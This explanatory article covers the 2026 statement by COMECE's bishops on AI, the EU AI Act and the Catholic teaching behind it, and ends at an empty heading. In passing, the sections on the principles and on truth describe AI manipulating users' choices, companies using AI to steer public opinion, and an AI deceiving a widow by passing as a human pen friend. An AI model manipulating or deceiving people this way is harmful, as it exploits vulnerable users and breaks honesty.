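# The EU Bishops' 2026 Statement on Europe's Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence

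## The bishops' commission, the EU and its AI law

On 16 October 2026 the Catholic bishops who represent their national conferences to the European Union adopted a statement titled *Europe's responsibility in the time of Artificial Intelligence*. In it, they ask the EU and its member states to apply eight principles that keep AI at the service of the human person, the common good and peace. The statement is of interest outside the church because the EU already has a detailed general law on AI, though its legislators have since postponed part of it, and because the EU treaties require the Union to maintain a dialogue with churches.

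The bishops adopted the statement at the end of a three-day meeting in Brussels, according to their press release, carried in ICN's *EU Bishops issue declaration on Artificial Intelligence*. Catholic Culture's *EU bishops issue statement on Europe and AI* describes the statement as two pages long. The meeting took its theme from *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on AI and the human person, which the Vatican had published on 25 May.

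### COMECE and the weight of its statements

The bishops acted through the Commission of the Bishops' Conferences of the European Union, or COMECE. A bishops' conference is the standing assembly of a country's Catholic bishops, and COMECE brings together the conferences of all the EU member states. According to COMECE's *History*, a group of bishops founded it on 3 March 1980 with the Holy See's approval, the year after the first direct elections to the European Parliament. The abbreviation comes from its original name, the Commission of the Episcopates of the European Community. Its eighth president, Bishop Mariano Crociata of Latina, Italy, has held the post since 2023.

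The Assembly makes the decisions and meets every spring and autumn. The bishops of each member state delegate one bishop to it, except that Denmark, Sweden and Finland share one. COMECE's *Plenary Assembly* also lists observers from Serbia, Switzerland, Scotland, England and Wales, and Ukraine. The Assembly elects the president and four vice-presidents for five-year terms, renewable once.

Between meetings, a small secretariat in Brussels follows EU policy and drafts positions. COMECE's *Annual Report 2025* names sixteen people, one of them a volunteer, and gives total spending for 2024 as €1,414,177, all funded by the national conferences. Ethics, research and health together accounted for 4% of that, about €57,000. Neither AI nor digital policy is among the nine policy areas listed on COMECE's website, so advisers who also cover other subjects handle AI.

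Six expert commissions support the secretariat. The national conferences appoint their members, and a bishop from the Assembly chairs each one. The Commission on Ethics covers research, innovation and health care, and follows the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission. Since 2017 the bishops' commission has brought in outside lawyers and scientists to suit the subject instead of keeping a fixed membership of outside specialists, according to COMECE's *Commission on Ethics*. Bishop Anton Jamnik of Slovenia presides, and the theologian Emmanuel Agius moderates the work.

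Two other Catholic bodies are easy to confuse with COMECE. The Council of the Bishops' Conferences of Europe covers the whole continent, not just the EU. The Apostolic Nunciature to the European Union is the pope's embassy in Brussels. Its head, the nuncio, represents the Holy See, whereas COMECE represents the bishops of the member states. The nuncio attends COMECE's meetings as a guest.

A COMECE statement has no legal force in the EU. COMECE cannot propose, vote on or block a law. COMECE's *Our Mission* describes the commission's statutory task as communicating the bishops' "opinions and views" to the EU institutions, and the institutions are free to set those views aside.

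The statement also does not bind Catholics as church law. Under canon 455, in the IntraText edition of the code, a bishops' conference may issue binding decrees only where general church law or a special mandate from the Holy See provides for it. Such a decree needs a two-thirds vote and a review in Rome before it takes effect. For declarations of doctrine, John Paul II's 1998 letter on the standing of bishops' conferences, *Apostolos suos*, requires either approval by every member bishop or approval by two thirds followed by the Holy See's formal consent, the *recognitio*. According to a 2024 analysis in the Jesuit magazine America, only the full assembly of a conference can issue such a declaration, not a subordinate body acting on its behalf.

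These rules concern conferences, and COMECE is a commission of delegates in which most of the EU's bishops have no seat. Its statements probably could not pass either test, and the October text is an appeal to public authorities, not a decree. A Catholic member of the European Parliament who disagrees with the bishops about, for example, when a set of AI rules should take effect breaks no church law by voting the other way. Where the bishops repeat what the pope taught in *Magnifica humanitas*, Catholics owe that teaching whatever respect they owe an encyclical, with or without COMECE's endorsement.

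### What Article 17 provides

Article 17 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the Union's two main treaties, gives COMECE a footing in EU law. It has applied since the Treaty of Lisbon came into force in 2009. Under its first paragraph, the Union respects the status that churches and religious communities have in national law and does not prejudice it, so a country may keep a state church or a strict separation of church and state. The second paragraph extends the same respect to "philosophical and non-confessional organisations", which in practice include humanist and secularist associations, among others. The third commits the Union, in recognition of "their identity and their specific contribution", to "an open, transparent and regular dialogue with these churches and organisations".

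COMECE's annual report describes this as a dialogue with churches and religious communities, and does not mention the philosophical organisations, which have the same entitlement. That equal entitlement matters when secularists object to the bishops' influence.

Article 17 requires the Union to hold an open, transparent and regular dialogue with churches and philosophical bodies. It does not require the Commission to consult churches before it proposes a law, or to answer or follow what they submit. Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union provides for a dialogue with civil society in general in the same terms, but Article 17 gives churches and philosophical bodies their own channel, with a named commissioner in charge of it.

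### Three terms from Catholic social teaching

The bishops address the EU partly in the language of Catholic social teaching, the church's teaching on society, work, politics and the economy, which is usually dated from the 1891 encyclical *Rerum novarum*. Three terms from this teaching recur in the statement and in the arguments about it.

- The common good is the set of social conditions that allow all people, and not only a majority, to flourish.
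- Solidarity is the duty of people and nations to treat one another's welfare as their own concern.
- Subsidiarity is the rule that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do well, and should help it where it cannot.

EU law also contains a narrower principle of subsidiarity. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, in areas where the Union shares power with the member states, it may act only if the states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better. The treaty rule determines which level of government should act, while the church's version also covers families, associations and local communities and includes a duty to help them. For AI, the European Commission argued that twenty-seven national laws would split the single market and protect people unevenly, and the EU's legislators accepted this argument for a single law.

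### Who makes and applies EU law on AI

The European Commission, the Union's executive, has the near-exclusive right to propose EU laws. Two bodies then amend and adopt them together: the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council of the European Union, in which ministers of the national governments vote. The European Council, a separate institution, consists of the heads of state or government, who set the Union's general direction and do not legislate. Even experienced observers confuse the two Councils. When COMECE welcomed the political deal on the AI law in February 2024, its press release named the "European Council" as Parliament's partner in the agreement, although the Council of the European Union had negotiated it.

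The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in December 2023, and both had formally adopted the Act by the end of May 2024. It came into force on 1 August 2024. KNA (2026), in *EU-Bischofskommission*, called it the world's first rulebook for AI. "First comprehensive rulebook" would be more accurate, since China had introduced binding rules for generative AI in 2023.

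The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without a national implementing law, but the EU and the member states share its enforcement. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models. National authorities designated by each government supervise nearly everything else, from recruitment software to chatbots. National legislators set the detailed rules on penalties within the Act's limits.

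The bishops address the member states as well as the Union because national governments vote on AI law in the Council and then staff and fund most of the authorities that apply it. These governments also keep the main responsibility for fields such as schooling and defence, where AI raises questions that an EU market law does not settle.

### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The Act bases most duties on how a system is used, not on the technology inside it. A language model that recommends films carries almost no obligations, but strict obligations apply if an employer uses the same model to rank job applicants. The Act, as adopted in 2024, has four main sets of rules.

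The Act's strictest rules are outright bans. Article 5 prohibits practices that the legislators considered incompatible with fundamental rights, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment and the use of AI to manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions. It also forbids emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre, for example, may not otherwise use software to infer from employees' voices whether they are bored or angry. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

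High-risk systems are lawful only under certain conditions. The category covers AI used in sensitive fields such as hiring, education, credit, welfare, policing, migration and the courts, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts or medical devices. Software that filters job applications is the standard example. Its provider must assess and reduce risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs and design the system so that a person can oversee and override it. An employer who uses the software must, among other duties, assign that oversight to someone competent and inform the workers or applicants concerned. A system in one of the listed fields is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow clerical task. This exception does not apply if the system profiles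 individuals.

Transparency duties apply where the main danger is that people do not know what they are dealing with. A chatbot on a bank's website must make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, sound or video) must disclose that the material is artificial, though the rules are lighter for work that is clearly satire or art.

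The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models because they have no single use by which to classify them. The models behind ChatGPT, for example, can each draft a letter, write code or summarise a medical file. Providers must document their models for the companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold meant to catch the most capable models. Providers of these models must also test for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

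Most AI systems in use, such as spam filters and video game opponents, fall outside these categories and so remain largely free of new obligations.

The legislators staggered the start dates to give companies and authorities time to prepare. This was the original timetable:

| Date | What was to begin |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force, with no duties for companies yet |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty on organisations to see that their staff understand the AI they use |
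| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of new general-purpose models; the deadline for governments to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and welfare; transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law; compliance for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 |

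The EU kept to the first three dates, but the Digital Omnibus, a later package of amendments, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. When the bishops met in Brussels in October 2026, employers and welfare offices were not yet bound by these duties, which had been due to start for hiring and welfare some ten weeks earlier.

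## What the October 2026 statement says

COMECE had planned since the summer to focus the bishops' autumn assembly, which produced the statement, on the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*. In July, two months after the Vatican published the encyclical, COMECE (2026) invited people who work on EU policy, journalists and the general public to a presentation of it in Brussels and to a Mass for Europe the following evening. Both events fell within the assembly, which met behind closed doors on 14–16 October.

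The assembly's theme was "Renewing the European Project in the Light of Magnifica humanitas" in the July notice and in the longer September announcement, COMECE's *Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical Magnifica humanitas to be presented in Brussels* (2026). In the October press release, which ICN carried, it was "Magnifica humanitas: Europe, Human Dignity and the Common Good". COMECE did not explain the change there, and it may only be a change of wording. The later title fits the adopted text more closely, since the first two principles begin with human dignity and the common good.

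Neither title mentions AI. The bishops had also invited Mairead McGuinness, the EU's special envoy for freedom of religion or belief outside the Union, to discuss how to promote that freedom, and Jean-Baptiste de Franssu, who chairs the board of the Collège des Bernardins in Paris, to discuss how to finance the common good in Europe's new geopolitical situation.

The public presentation took place on the first evening, Wednesday 14 October, at the Chapel for Europe in Brussels. Bishop Paul Tighe, secretary of the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education, gave the main address, according to an EWTN report published in Portuguese by Gazeta do Povo as *Bispos da União Europeia definem 8 princípios para controlar a inteligência artificial* (2026). COMECE had also announced Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, and said there would be further speakers. *Evropski škofje*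 (2026), a report in the Slovenian Catholic weekly Družina, mentions a panel of experts but names none of them. Neither report mentions McNamara, the only legislator on the advertised programme, so it is unclear whether he spoke.

According to Družina, the talks kept returning to the question of who human beings are, where they are going and what they want to be. Družina reports that rules for AI are necessary but very shaky without ethical foundations. It describes AI as a human product that seems to be growing stronger than its makers, but that also makes many tasks easier. Družina does not attribute these points to individual speakers, and its photographs came from Bishop Jamnik, the president of COMECE's ethics commission. It is therefore a better guide to the mood of the meeting than to what Tighe argued.

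The pope was in hospital throughout the assembly. He had surgery for lung cancer on 13 October, the day before it opened, and the bishops sent him a telegram wishing him a quick recovery. They published the statement on 19 October, three days after adopting it. COMECE's release does not include a vote count or name the drafters. Jamnik had reported to the assembly on his commission's work over the past year, so the commission may have written a draft, but this is unconfirmed.

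### The argument before the principles

According to COMECE's summary, the bishops begin by acknowledging that AI offers significant opportunities for "integral human development" and the common good. Integral human development is a Catholic term for the progress of the whole person and of every people, in health, education, culture and spiritual life as well as income. A diagnostic tool that helps a rural clinic catch a disease early would count as such an opportunity, but one that only raised a company's profits would need further justification.

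The bishops set these opportunities against "profound anthropological, ethical, social and legal questions". Anthropological questions are about what a human being is, for instance whether a machine could supply what a friend or a judge does. The ethical questions concern what people ought to do with the technology, the social ones its effects on communities, and the legal ones the resulting rights and liabilities. COMECE's summary gives no examples, but it puts the anthropological questions first, which matches Družina's account of the talks. The AI Act instead starts with how a system is used and the risk of that use.

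The bishops then recognise "the efforts already undertaken to regulate AI" and encourage the EU to lead in this field in accordance with its founding values. The release does not name the AI Act, which COMECE (2024) had welcomed by name. It also does not mention the Digital Omnibus, whose postponement of the high-risk duties was the most recent large change to the law. It is unclear from the release whether the bishops regret the delay, accept it or took no position.

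Beyond regulation, the bishops want Europe to act "with urgency, ambition and responsibility" to strengthen its digital capacities and take part in the research, design and development of AI. Their aim is a "genuinely human-centred vision" of the technology. The summary does not specify how much Europe should spend or what it should build. The reasoning is presumably that a system's designers make many of the important choices before any regulator sees it. A Union that only bought AI from elsewhere would have to accept most of those choices.

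The bishops also ask the EU to take a leading part in international cooperation on AI and, in doing so, to ensure respect for human rights, prevent harmful uses and promote fair access to the benefits. Fair access would presumably matter most to poorer countries, which may be affected by AI while having little of the computing power or expertise behind it.

The bishops say responsibility for all this is shared by European institutions, businesses, intermediary organisations, educational communities and citizens. The list omits national governments, although the bishops address the principles to them by name. Intermediary organisations stand between the individual and the state, and include trade unions, professional associations, charities and, on most definitions, churches. Including them fits the church's idea of subsidiarity. But the release does not set out what each group should do.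 It gives a school and a software company the same responsibility, though the company can change the product and the school can usually only decide whether to use it.

### The eight principles

The bishops "strongly encourage" the EU and its member states to implement eight principles at home and promote them in international forums. The request is mild because the bishops have no power to command, but seven of the eight principles use the word "must". COMECE's summary states each principle in a single sentence whose subject is AI or an abstraction such as dignity or democracy, rather than a person or institution that is supposed to act. Anyone applying the principles therefore has to work out who is responsible for carrying them out.

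The first principle puts human dignity and human agency above other aims. Dignity, in the church's usage, is the worth all people have regardless of their age, ability or usefulness. Agency is people's capacity to decide and act for themselves and to answer for what they do. The bishops ask that both remain "paramount", which means efficiency and profit have to give way when they conflict with either. If a welfare office uses software to flag suspicious claims, for example, an official should be able to understand a flag and overrule it, and a claimant should not lose an income because of a score that nobody has examined. Lawmakers, the offices that use such systems and the engineers who design them would all have to act. How much human control is enough remains open, because an official who approves three hundred automated decisions a day decides very little in practice, even with the formal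 power to overrule them.

The second principle sets five standards for technological innovation: the common good, solidarity, subsidiarity, care for creation and justice. Care for creation is the church's term for responsibility towards the natural world, and for AI it would apply to the electricity and water that data centres use. The principle covers innovation in general, not only AI, and concerns the direction of research and investment more than the conduct of any single system. It therefore applies mainly to those who award research grants, sign public contracts and approve construction, and to companies that choose what to develop. The five standards can conflict. A large public computing centre might serve the common good by giving hospitals and universities capacity they could not afford alone, but still strain the local water supply. Under subsidiarity, the district would have a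 say in the decision, though solidarity might mean accepting some of the burden. The bishops do not rank the five standards.

The third principle is that responsibility, transparency and accountability must accompany AI. These terms often appear together in policy documents, but they mean different things. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans acts responsibly if it checks the system for errors before relying on it. It is transparent if applicants learn that a machine assessed them and on what grounds. It is accountable if a rejected applicant can challenge the result and someone has to answer for a mistake. Developers, the companies that use their systems, supervisory authorities and courts would each have a part. The principle does not specify how to divide these roles when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to customers. It also does not specify what information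 each person should receive. An applicant needs a reason in plain language, while an inspector may need the test results and the data.

The bishops' fourth principle is that AI must not become "a source of discrimination, exclusion or manipulation". Discrimination would occur if hiring software marked down women or people with foreign names. Exclusion is broader, and could include an elderly man who can no longer reach his health insurer because it has replaced its telephone line with a chatbot. Manipulation means steering people's choices by exploiting their weaknesses, as a gambling app might if it learned when each user was least able to stop. Employers, public offices and online platforms would have to look for these effects, and developers would have to test for them. The word "source" suggests that results count as well as intentions, so a company could fall short without meaning to.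 The hardest boundary to draw is between manipulation and ordinary persuasion, such as advertising. The principle as summarised offers no test for when personalised influence goes too far.

Under the fifth principle, AI must not "diminish or displace the uniqueness of the human person", and nobody may reduce human beings to data or commodities. The second requirement takes up a point from the encyclical, in which Leo XIV asks people not to reduce a person's worth to data, as KNA reported in *EU-Bischofskommission*. Darmoros (2026) chose this requirement for a headline in *Biskupi UE*. It would concern employers who judge their staff by productivity scores alone, or data brokers who sell profiles of people who have never heard of them.

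The fifth principle overlaps with the first, because both protect the worth of the person, but each covers cases the other doesn't. A man who freely sells a complete record of his private life keeps his agency, yet he has arguably turned himself into a commodity. A doctor whose hospital requires her to follow a machine's recommendation loses agency, though no one has treated her as data. The word "displace" in the fifth principle is ambiguous. It might refer to machines that replace carers, teachers or friends, to machines that take people's jobs, or only to the belief that a machine can be a person. These readings lead to very different policies. The question of jobs is especially awkward because *Magnifica humanitas* discusses work at length, and none of the eight principles in COMECE's list mentions it.

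The sixth principle, that the "digital and technological commons" require responsible governance, is probably the least specified of the eight. Commons are resources that many people share, such as a village pasture or a fishing ground. Digital examples include open-source software, technical standards and public collections of data. On this narrow reading, the bishops are asking governments, research funders and standards bodies to maintain shared resources and to stop a few users from exhausting or enclosing them. The encyclical points to a broader reading. According to Agence Europe's *Pope warns against risk of dehumanisation linked to AI*, the pope warned in it that large economic and technological players, rather than states, often control platforms, infrastructure, data and computing power. If the bishops count these privately owned systems as commons too, the principle would justify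 public rules over some of the world's richest companies. Those companies would dispute that their systems are commons, and the one-sentence version of the principle does not indicate which reading the bishops intend.

The seventh principle concerns the protection of democracy and the rule of law. The danger to democracy is more familiar. For example, a fabricated recording of a candidate may circulate the day before an election, too late for anyone to correct it. The rule of law requires that public authorities obey the law and that people can challenge them in court. AI could weaken it if a ministry refused permits on the advice of software whose reasoning no judge could review. Electoral authorities, platforms, courts and governments would all need to act, though the principle presents governments as a possible threat as well as protectors. The principle does not address the conflict that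 any such protection creates. The more power an authority has to remove false political content, the more easily it can remove true content that it dislikes.

The eighth principle is the most demanding because it requires AI to contribute to peace and human fraternity, not just avoid harm. Fraternity is the church's word for a bond among all people as members of one family, across borders and religions. Machine translation between neighbours who do not share a language would be a modest contribution, as would better drought forecasts where water shortages feed conflict. The main duty would fall on national governments, which control armies and conduct most diplomacy, and on the EU where they let it act for them. The sentence in COMECE's list does not mention weapons, so it is unclear whether the principle rules any out. A defence minister could argue that a system that deters an attack contributes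 to peace.

### How the statement ends

The bishops close by saying that AI must remain "a means" in the service of the person, the common good and peace. They write that its future should depend on what dignity, responsibility, solidarity and fraternity require, and "not only" on what technology can do. COMECE's release paraphrases this passage as also referring to economic interests, which the two sentences it quotes do not mention. The phrase "not only" leaves engineers and markets a legitimate part in deciding AI's direction.

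COMECE's summary mentions no article of law, deadline or company. When COMECE wants to influence a particular bill, it writes more technical texts, such as its July 2026 position paper on "EU Inc.", a proposed legal framework for European companies (COMECE, 2026). The October statement, as COMECE presents it, is a declaration of principles that officials can use to judge a law, and it proposes no amendments. Such broad principles are hard to enforce, and people who disagree about policy can easily welcome them. An official who defends the delay to the high-risk duties could cite the call for stronger digital capacities, and a campaigner who opposes the delay could cite the demand for accountability.

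The statement ends with a promise, quoted by Catholic Culture, that the church "will continue to accompany the European Union" on a path that safeguards the human person. The bishops do not say how the church will do this.

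## Why the bishops make human dignity the measure of AI

COMECE's summary lists the eight principles without giving reasons for them. The reasons come mainly from Leo XIV's *Magnifica humanitas*, which the bishops refer to in the statement, according to *EU-Bischofskommission*. Leo XIV starts from the claim that every person has a worth that does not depend on performance. He adds that technology reflects the priorities of those who build it, and that a few companies control much of the data, computing power and platforms behind AI. He concludes that public authorities must direct AI towards the common good.

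The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by its departments for doctrine and for culture, covers many of the same topics. It fills in part of this reasoning by explaining how the church distinguishes human intelligence from AI.

### From human worth to public rules

Leo bases human worth on the belief that God made people in his own image. In *The Pope’s Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, Su (2026) summarises the church's view of human beings as embodied, relational, affective and capable of conscience, and adds that nobody can have these traits without being vulnerable. On this view, weakness is part of human life and does not lessen a person's worth.

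In no. 34 of *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican warns that people who equate human intelligence too closely with AI may come to value one another for the work they can do. It holds that dignity stays intact even in those who cannot use their abilities, such as an unborn child, an unconscious person or an older person who is suffering. This point matters more as machines improve, and the Vatican accepts in no. 9 that AI can already surpass people in many fields. On this view, an accountant whom software outperforms keeps her full worth even if she loses her job. Cardinal Czerny (2026), in a speech on the day the encyclical appeared, said that a person is always more than a list of achievements, a data profile or anything that a machine could simulate. He called this conviction perhaps the most original Christian contribution to the debate.

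Leo holds that technology is never neutral, according to a summary in the magazine Humanist Perspectives. The Vatican makes the same claim in nos. 36 and 41 of its note, saying that technological products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators. Suppose a hospital buys software to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The nurse sees only a list of names, but the engineer who set the software to minimise the average wait made a moral choice, because the sickest patients might do better under another rule. Since a person made that choice, a person can answer for it. In no. 44, the Vatican asks for accountability at each stage of a decision made with AI, with ultimate responsibility resting on the human decision-makers.

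Leo then warns against power "in the hands of a few", as Agence Europe reported. This warning is more serious if products carry their makers' priorities, because a small group's priorities will then shape the lives of a great many people, even if nobody means any harm. The Vatican also fears deliberate abuse. In no. 53 it describes how companies could use AI to steer public opinion for their own gain, and in no. 64 it raises the possibility that only large AI companies, not the businesses that use their products, will benefit from the value AI creates.

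The Vatican places responsibility for AI at "every level of society" in no. 42 and names subsidiarity as a guide, so a school or a hospital should keep the decisions it can make well. The conclusion about public authority is therefore not a demand for state control. Emmanuel Agius, moderator of the bishops' ethics commission, has applied the argument to EU policy. According to COMECE, he said that technical regulation alone is not enough, and that a robust understanding of human dignity and a commitment to the common good must guide it.

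COMECE's release does not tie individual principles to the encyclical, so the matching in this table is a reconstruction.

| Step in the argument | Principles that rely on it most |
|---|---|
| A person's worth does not depend on performance | 1 (dignity and agency), 5 (human uniqueness) |
| Technology carries its makers' priorities | 3 (responsibility, transparency, accountability), 4 (no discrimination, exclusion or manipulation) |
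| A few companies control data, computing power and platforms | 6 (digital commons), 7 (democracy and the rule of law) |
| Public authority must direct AI towards the common good | 2 (standards for innovation), 8 (peace and fraternity) |

Some of the principles do not match the steps exactly. For example, the fourth principle also depends on the first step, because discrimination is wrong only if the people it harms have equal worth.

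### What the encyclical asks for in practice

In nos. 106–107 Leo calls for legal frameworks, independent oversight and informed users. Laws need independent inspectors because enforcement would otherwise rely on what companies report about themselves. Inspectors can publish their findings, but they need a law to compel anyone to act on them. Neither would stop a teacher from copying a chatbot's mistake into a lesson, so users also need to understand what they are using.

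The Vatican explains in no. 46 of *Antiqua et nova* that users share the responsibility because they remain answerable for the power they delegate when they rely on AI for a task and follow its results. This is convincing for the teacher, but less so for a man whose bank rejects his loan application on a program's advice, because he delegated nothing. Information helps him only if he can contest the decision, so his protection depends almost entirely on the law and the inspectors.

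Leo also discusses "alignment", researchers' efforts to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, in no. 107. Steven Umbrello, a philosopher of technology, considers this discussion the encyclical's most original contribution, according to the National Catholic Register's *A Hopeful Document*. Alignment is a good test of the claim that technology carries its makers' priorities, because developers have to decide whose values to use. A company could privately choose values on behalf of millions of customers, even if its model then followed them perfectly. Independent oversight would then need to cover how the values are chosen as well as whether the model follows them.

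In no. 173 of the encyclical, Leo extends the argument about human worth to workers whom users never see, the underpaid people who do the exhausting labour of training and maintaining AI models. Umbrello told the National Catholic Register that most of those who label data and moderate content for Silicon Valley chatbots are young, most are women, and most live in the Global South. He said they look at disturbing material for hours, often for pennies. None of the bishops' principles mentions these workers, but the fifth, which forbids treating people as commodities, plainly covers them. It would require European buyers of AI to ask how a supplier pays and protects its labellers.

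The church's concern with truth goes beyond false news. The Vatican writes in its note that the desire for truth is part of human nature (no. 21). Deception therefore wrongs people even when they lose nothing by it. The Vatican also says that nobody should ever misrepresent AI as a person, and that doing so for fraud is a grave ethical violation (no. 62). On this account, a widow who confides for months in an AI she believes is a human pen friend has been wronged, even if the conversations comforted her and she never sent any money.

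The case for shared digital goods rests partly on who controls them and partly on where they come from. The Vatican observes in no. 3 that developers can train AI on the results of human creativity. A translation model learns from millions of sentences by people, most of whom never agreed to contribute. It seems reasonable that the public should have some say over a resource it largely wrote. But the company that builds the model also pays for the engineers, chips and electricity, and the origin of the data does not determine how large the public's say should be, which the bishops' sixth principle leaves to legislators.

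### How the church distinguishes human from artificial intelligence

The Vatican argues in no. 10 of *Antiqua et nova* that the word "intelligence" refers to a faculty of the whole person in humans but is used functionally in AI, where researchers call a system intelligent because of what it can do. The classic example is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The Vatican objects in no. 11 that such a test measures only whether the responses are suitable, however the machine generates them, and leaves out most of human experience, including emotion and moral and religious sensibility. It concludes in no. 12 that AI can perform tasks but cannot think.

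This conclusion draws on an account of the mind that goes back to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. He distinguished reason, the ability to work through an argument step by step, from intellect, the ability to grasp a truth directly. The Vatican treats them as two ways one intelligence operates (no. 14), and adds that this intelligence belongs to a body and develops through relationships (nos. 16–18). A friend who knows the right thing to say at a funeral shows this kind of intelligence, which she learned partly from her own losses. AI has no living body and no childhood. It learns from records of other people's experiences, which the Vatican considers fundamentally different from growing up.

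The Vatican draws several practical conclusions from this. Only a human being is a moral agent, so nobody may shift the blame for a decision onto a machine (no. 39). AI is "a tool, not a person" (no. 59). The Vatican worries that children who get used to chatbots may treat people the same way, and may see a teacher as a mere dispenser of information (no. 60). It approves of AI that helps people form real connections with one another, but considers it harmful when it takes the place of other people (no. 63).

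Parts of the note are out of date. In no. 8 the Vatican describes AI systems as typically "narrow", each built for a limited function, which does not fit general-purpose models. This matters less than it may seem, because the church never based human worth on being better at tasks. The claim that AI cannot think is more vulnerable to new evidence.

### Which steps a non-believer can accept

Leo seems to have written with non-believers in mind. The National Catholic Register's *Magnifica Humanitas* points out that humanity is the grammatical subject of the encyclical's first sentence, whereas John Paul II began with Christ. Leo describes humanity's task in terms of dignity, justice and fraternity, none of them specifically Christian. This is deliberate, according to the article, because people who have lost their sense of human grandeur need a natural humanism before a Christian one can make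 sense to them.

Some secular readers share the encyclical's concerns. An article in Humanist Perspectives endorses its argument once it is "stripped of its theological wrapper", including the claim that no gain in efficiency can replace the irreducible worth of every human being. The article also describes the encyclical as, in places, a sharper critique of concentrated power than most secular progressive organisations have produced. *Two Magnificences A Secular Response to Magnifica Humanitas*, published on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, shares the pope's concern but approaches it from medicine and the design of governance.

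Anyone can check the claims about makers' priorities and concentrated control against evidence, without religious faith. Human worth is harder to establish without faith, because secular thinkers who affirm it disagree about its basis. Followers of Kant base it on the capacity to reason and to act on moral principles. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on welfare, give weight to the capacity to suffer, which many animals share. On either view, the Vatican's examples of the unborn child and the unconscious patient become disputed cases. A humanist and a bishop can therefore agree that every person has dignity and still disagree about whom that includes. This disagreement hardly matters for most questions about AI, because they concern people such as job applicants and welfare claimants, whom all these views include.

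Edward Harcourt, in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, argues that human uniqueness needs no theological foundation. He rejects the choice many people think they face between accepting an immaterial soul, along with a good deal of theology, and accepting that humans are machines, in which case a more powerful machine might seem to deserve our place. He draws instead on "Eating Meat and Eating People", a 1978 essay by the American philosopher Cora Diamond. Diamond observed that we refuse to eat our dead because a person is not something to eat, rather than because of some capacity the dead have, and that we learn what a person is through practices such as giving names and holding funerals.

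If Diamond is right, human standing rests on our practices and requires neither a soul nor a list of abilities. But those practices can change. People already give names to chatbots, and some may come to mourn them. A secular reader therefore has an independent reason to share the Vatican's worry about treating machines as people, though this reasoning also makes human uniqueness look less secure than a bishop would accept.

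Both believers and non-believers object to the conclusion that public authority must direct AI, because it depends on politics. A writer on a University of Vienna blog finds it puzzling, if not contradictory, that Leo attacks the technology industry's "anti-human vision" but assumes that governments can regulate today's corporations. The New York Times called the encyclical "disappointingly mild", which Cusack (2026), in *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age*, takes to mean that Leo offered no radical institutional or economic remedies. A defender could answer the Vienna objection that governments have a duty to try to regulate companies even when it is difficult. The complaint about mildness is harder to answer. If control is as concentrated as Leo says, oversight and better-informed users may be too weak, and the argument seems to support breaking up companies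 or building public alternatives.

### Whether dignity can decide a hard case

An older objection comes from the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin, who argued in a 2003 British Medical Journal editorial that dignity means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy, and that medical ethics could drop the concept without loss. When a robot helps a frail man wash, for example, he may feel that it protects his dignity because no stranger sees him naked, while his daughter may feel that it offends his dignity because the carer it replaced was the only person who touched him all day. Both use the word correctly, so appealing to dignity does not settle whether the care home should buy the robot.

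Catholic teaching distinguishes several senses of dignity. The Engelsberg Ideas essay *What the Vatican gets right, and wrong, about AI* applies the four categories in *Dignitas infinita*, the Vatican's 2024 declaration on human dignity. Ontological dignity belongs to people simply because they exist, and they can never lose it. Moral dignity depends on how they use their freedom, social dignity on the conditions in which they live, and existential dignity on whether they can experience their own life as worth living. The essay considers whether AI enhances or diminishes dignity in these categories, and argues that the Catholic critique too often finds that AI does not enhance it.

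These distinctions clarify the disagreement over the robot. The father and daughter agree about his ontological dignity, which no machine could reduce. They disagree about his social and existential dignity, where his own account of his life should presumably carry great weight. But the four categories are not ranked, so if the robot made him feel better but left him more isolated, someone would still have to weigh one effect against the other.

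Dignity is more useful as a limit. The Vatican writes in no. 54 of its note that nobody may violate human dignity for the sake of efficiency, and courts have enforced limits of this type. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people on board. The judges held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects, and that saving others could not justify this. Macklin's formula of respect for persons might lead to the same verdict, but the judges based their ruling on dignity.

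Applied to AI, the same reasoning would rule out a hospital program that denied care to disabled patients because it cost too much, even if the savings paid for more treatment elsewhere. It would give much less guidance on how many staff should review the program's ordinary recommendations. European law also allows countries to draw the limit in different places. In the 2004 Omega case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted a German ban on a laser game in which players simulated killing, although the game was legal in Britain. The judges did not require all member states to share one conception of dignity. If the EU made dignity its measure for AI, it would therefore still need detailed legislation to keep the limits from varying between countries.

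### Whether human uniqueness depends on what machines lack

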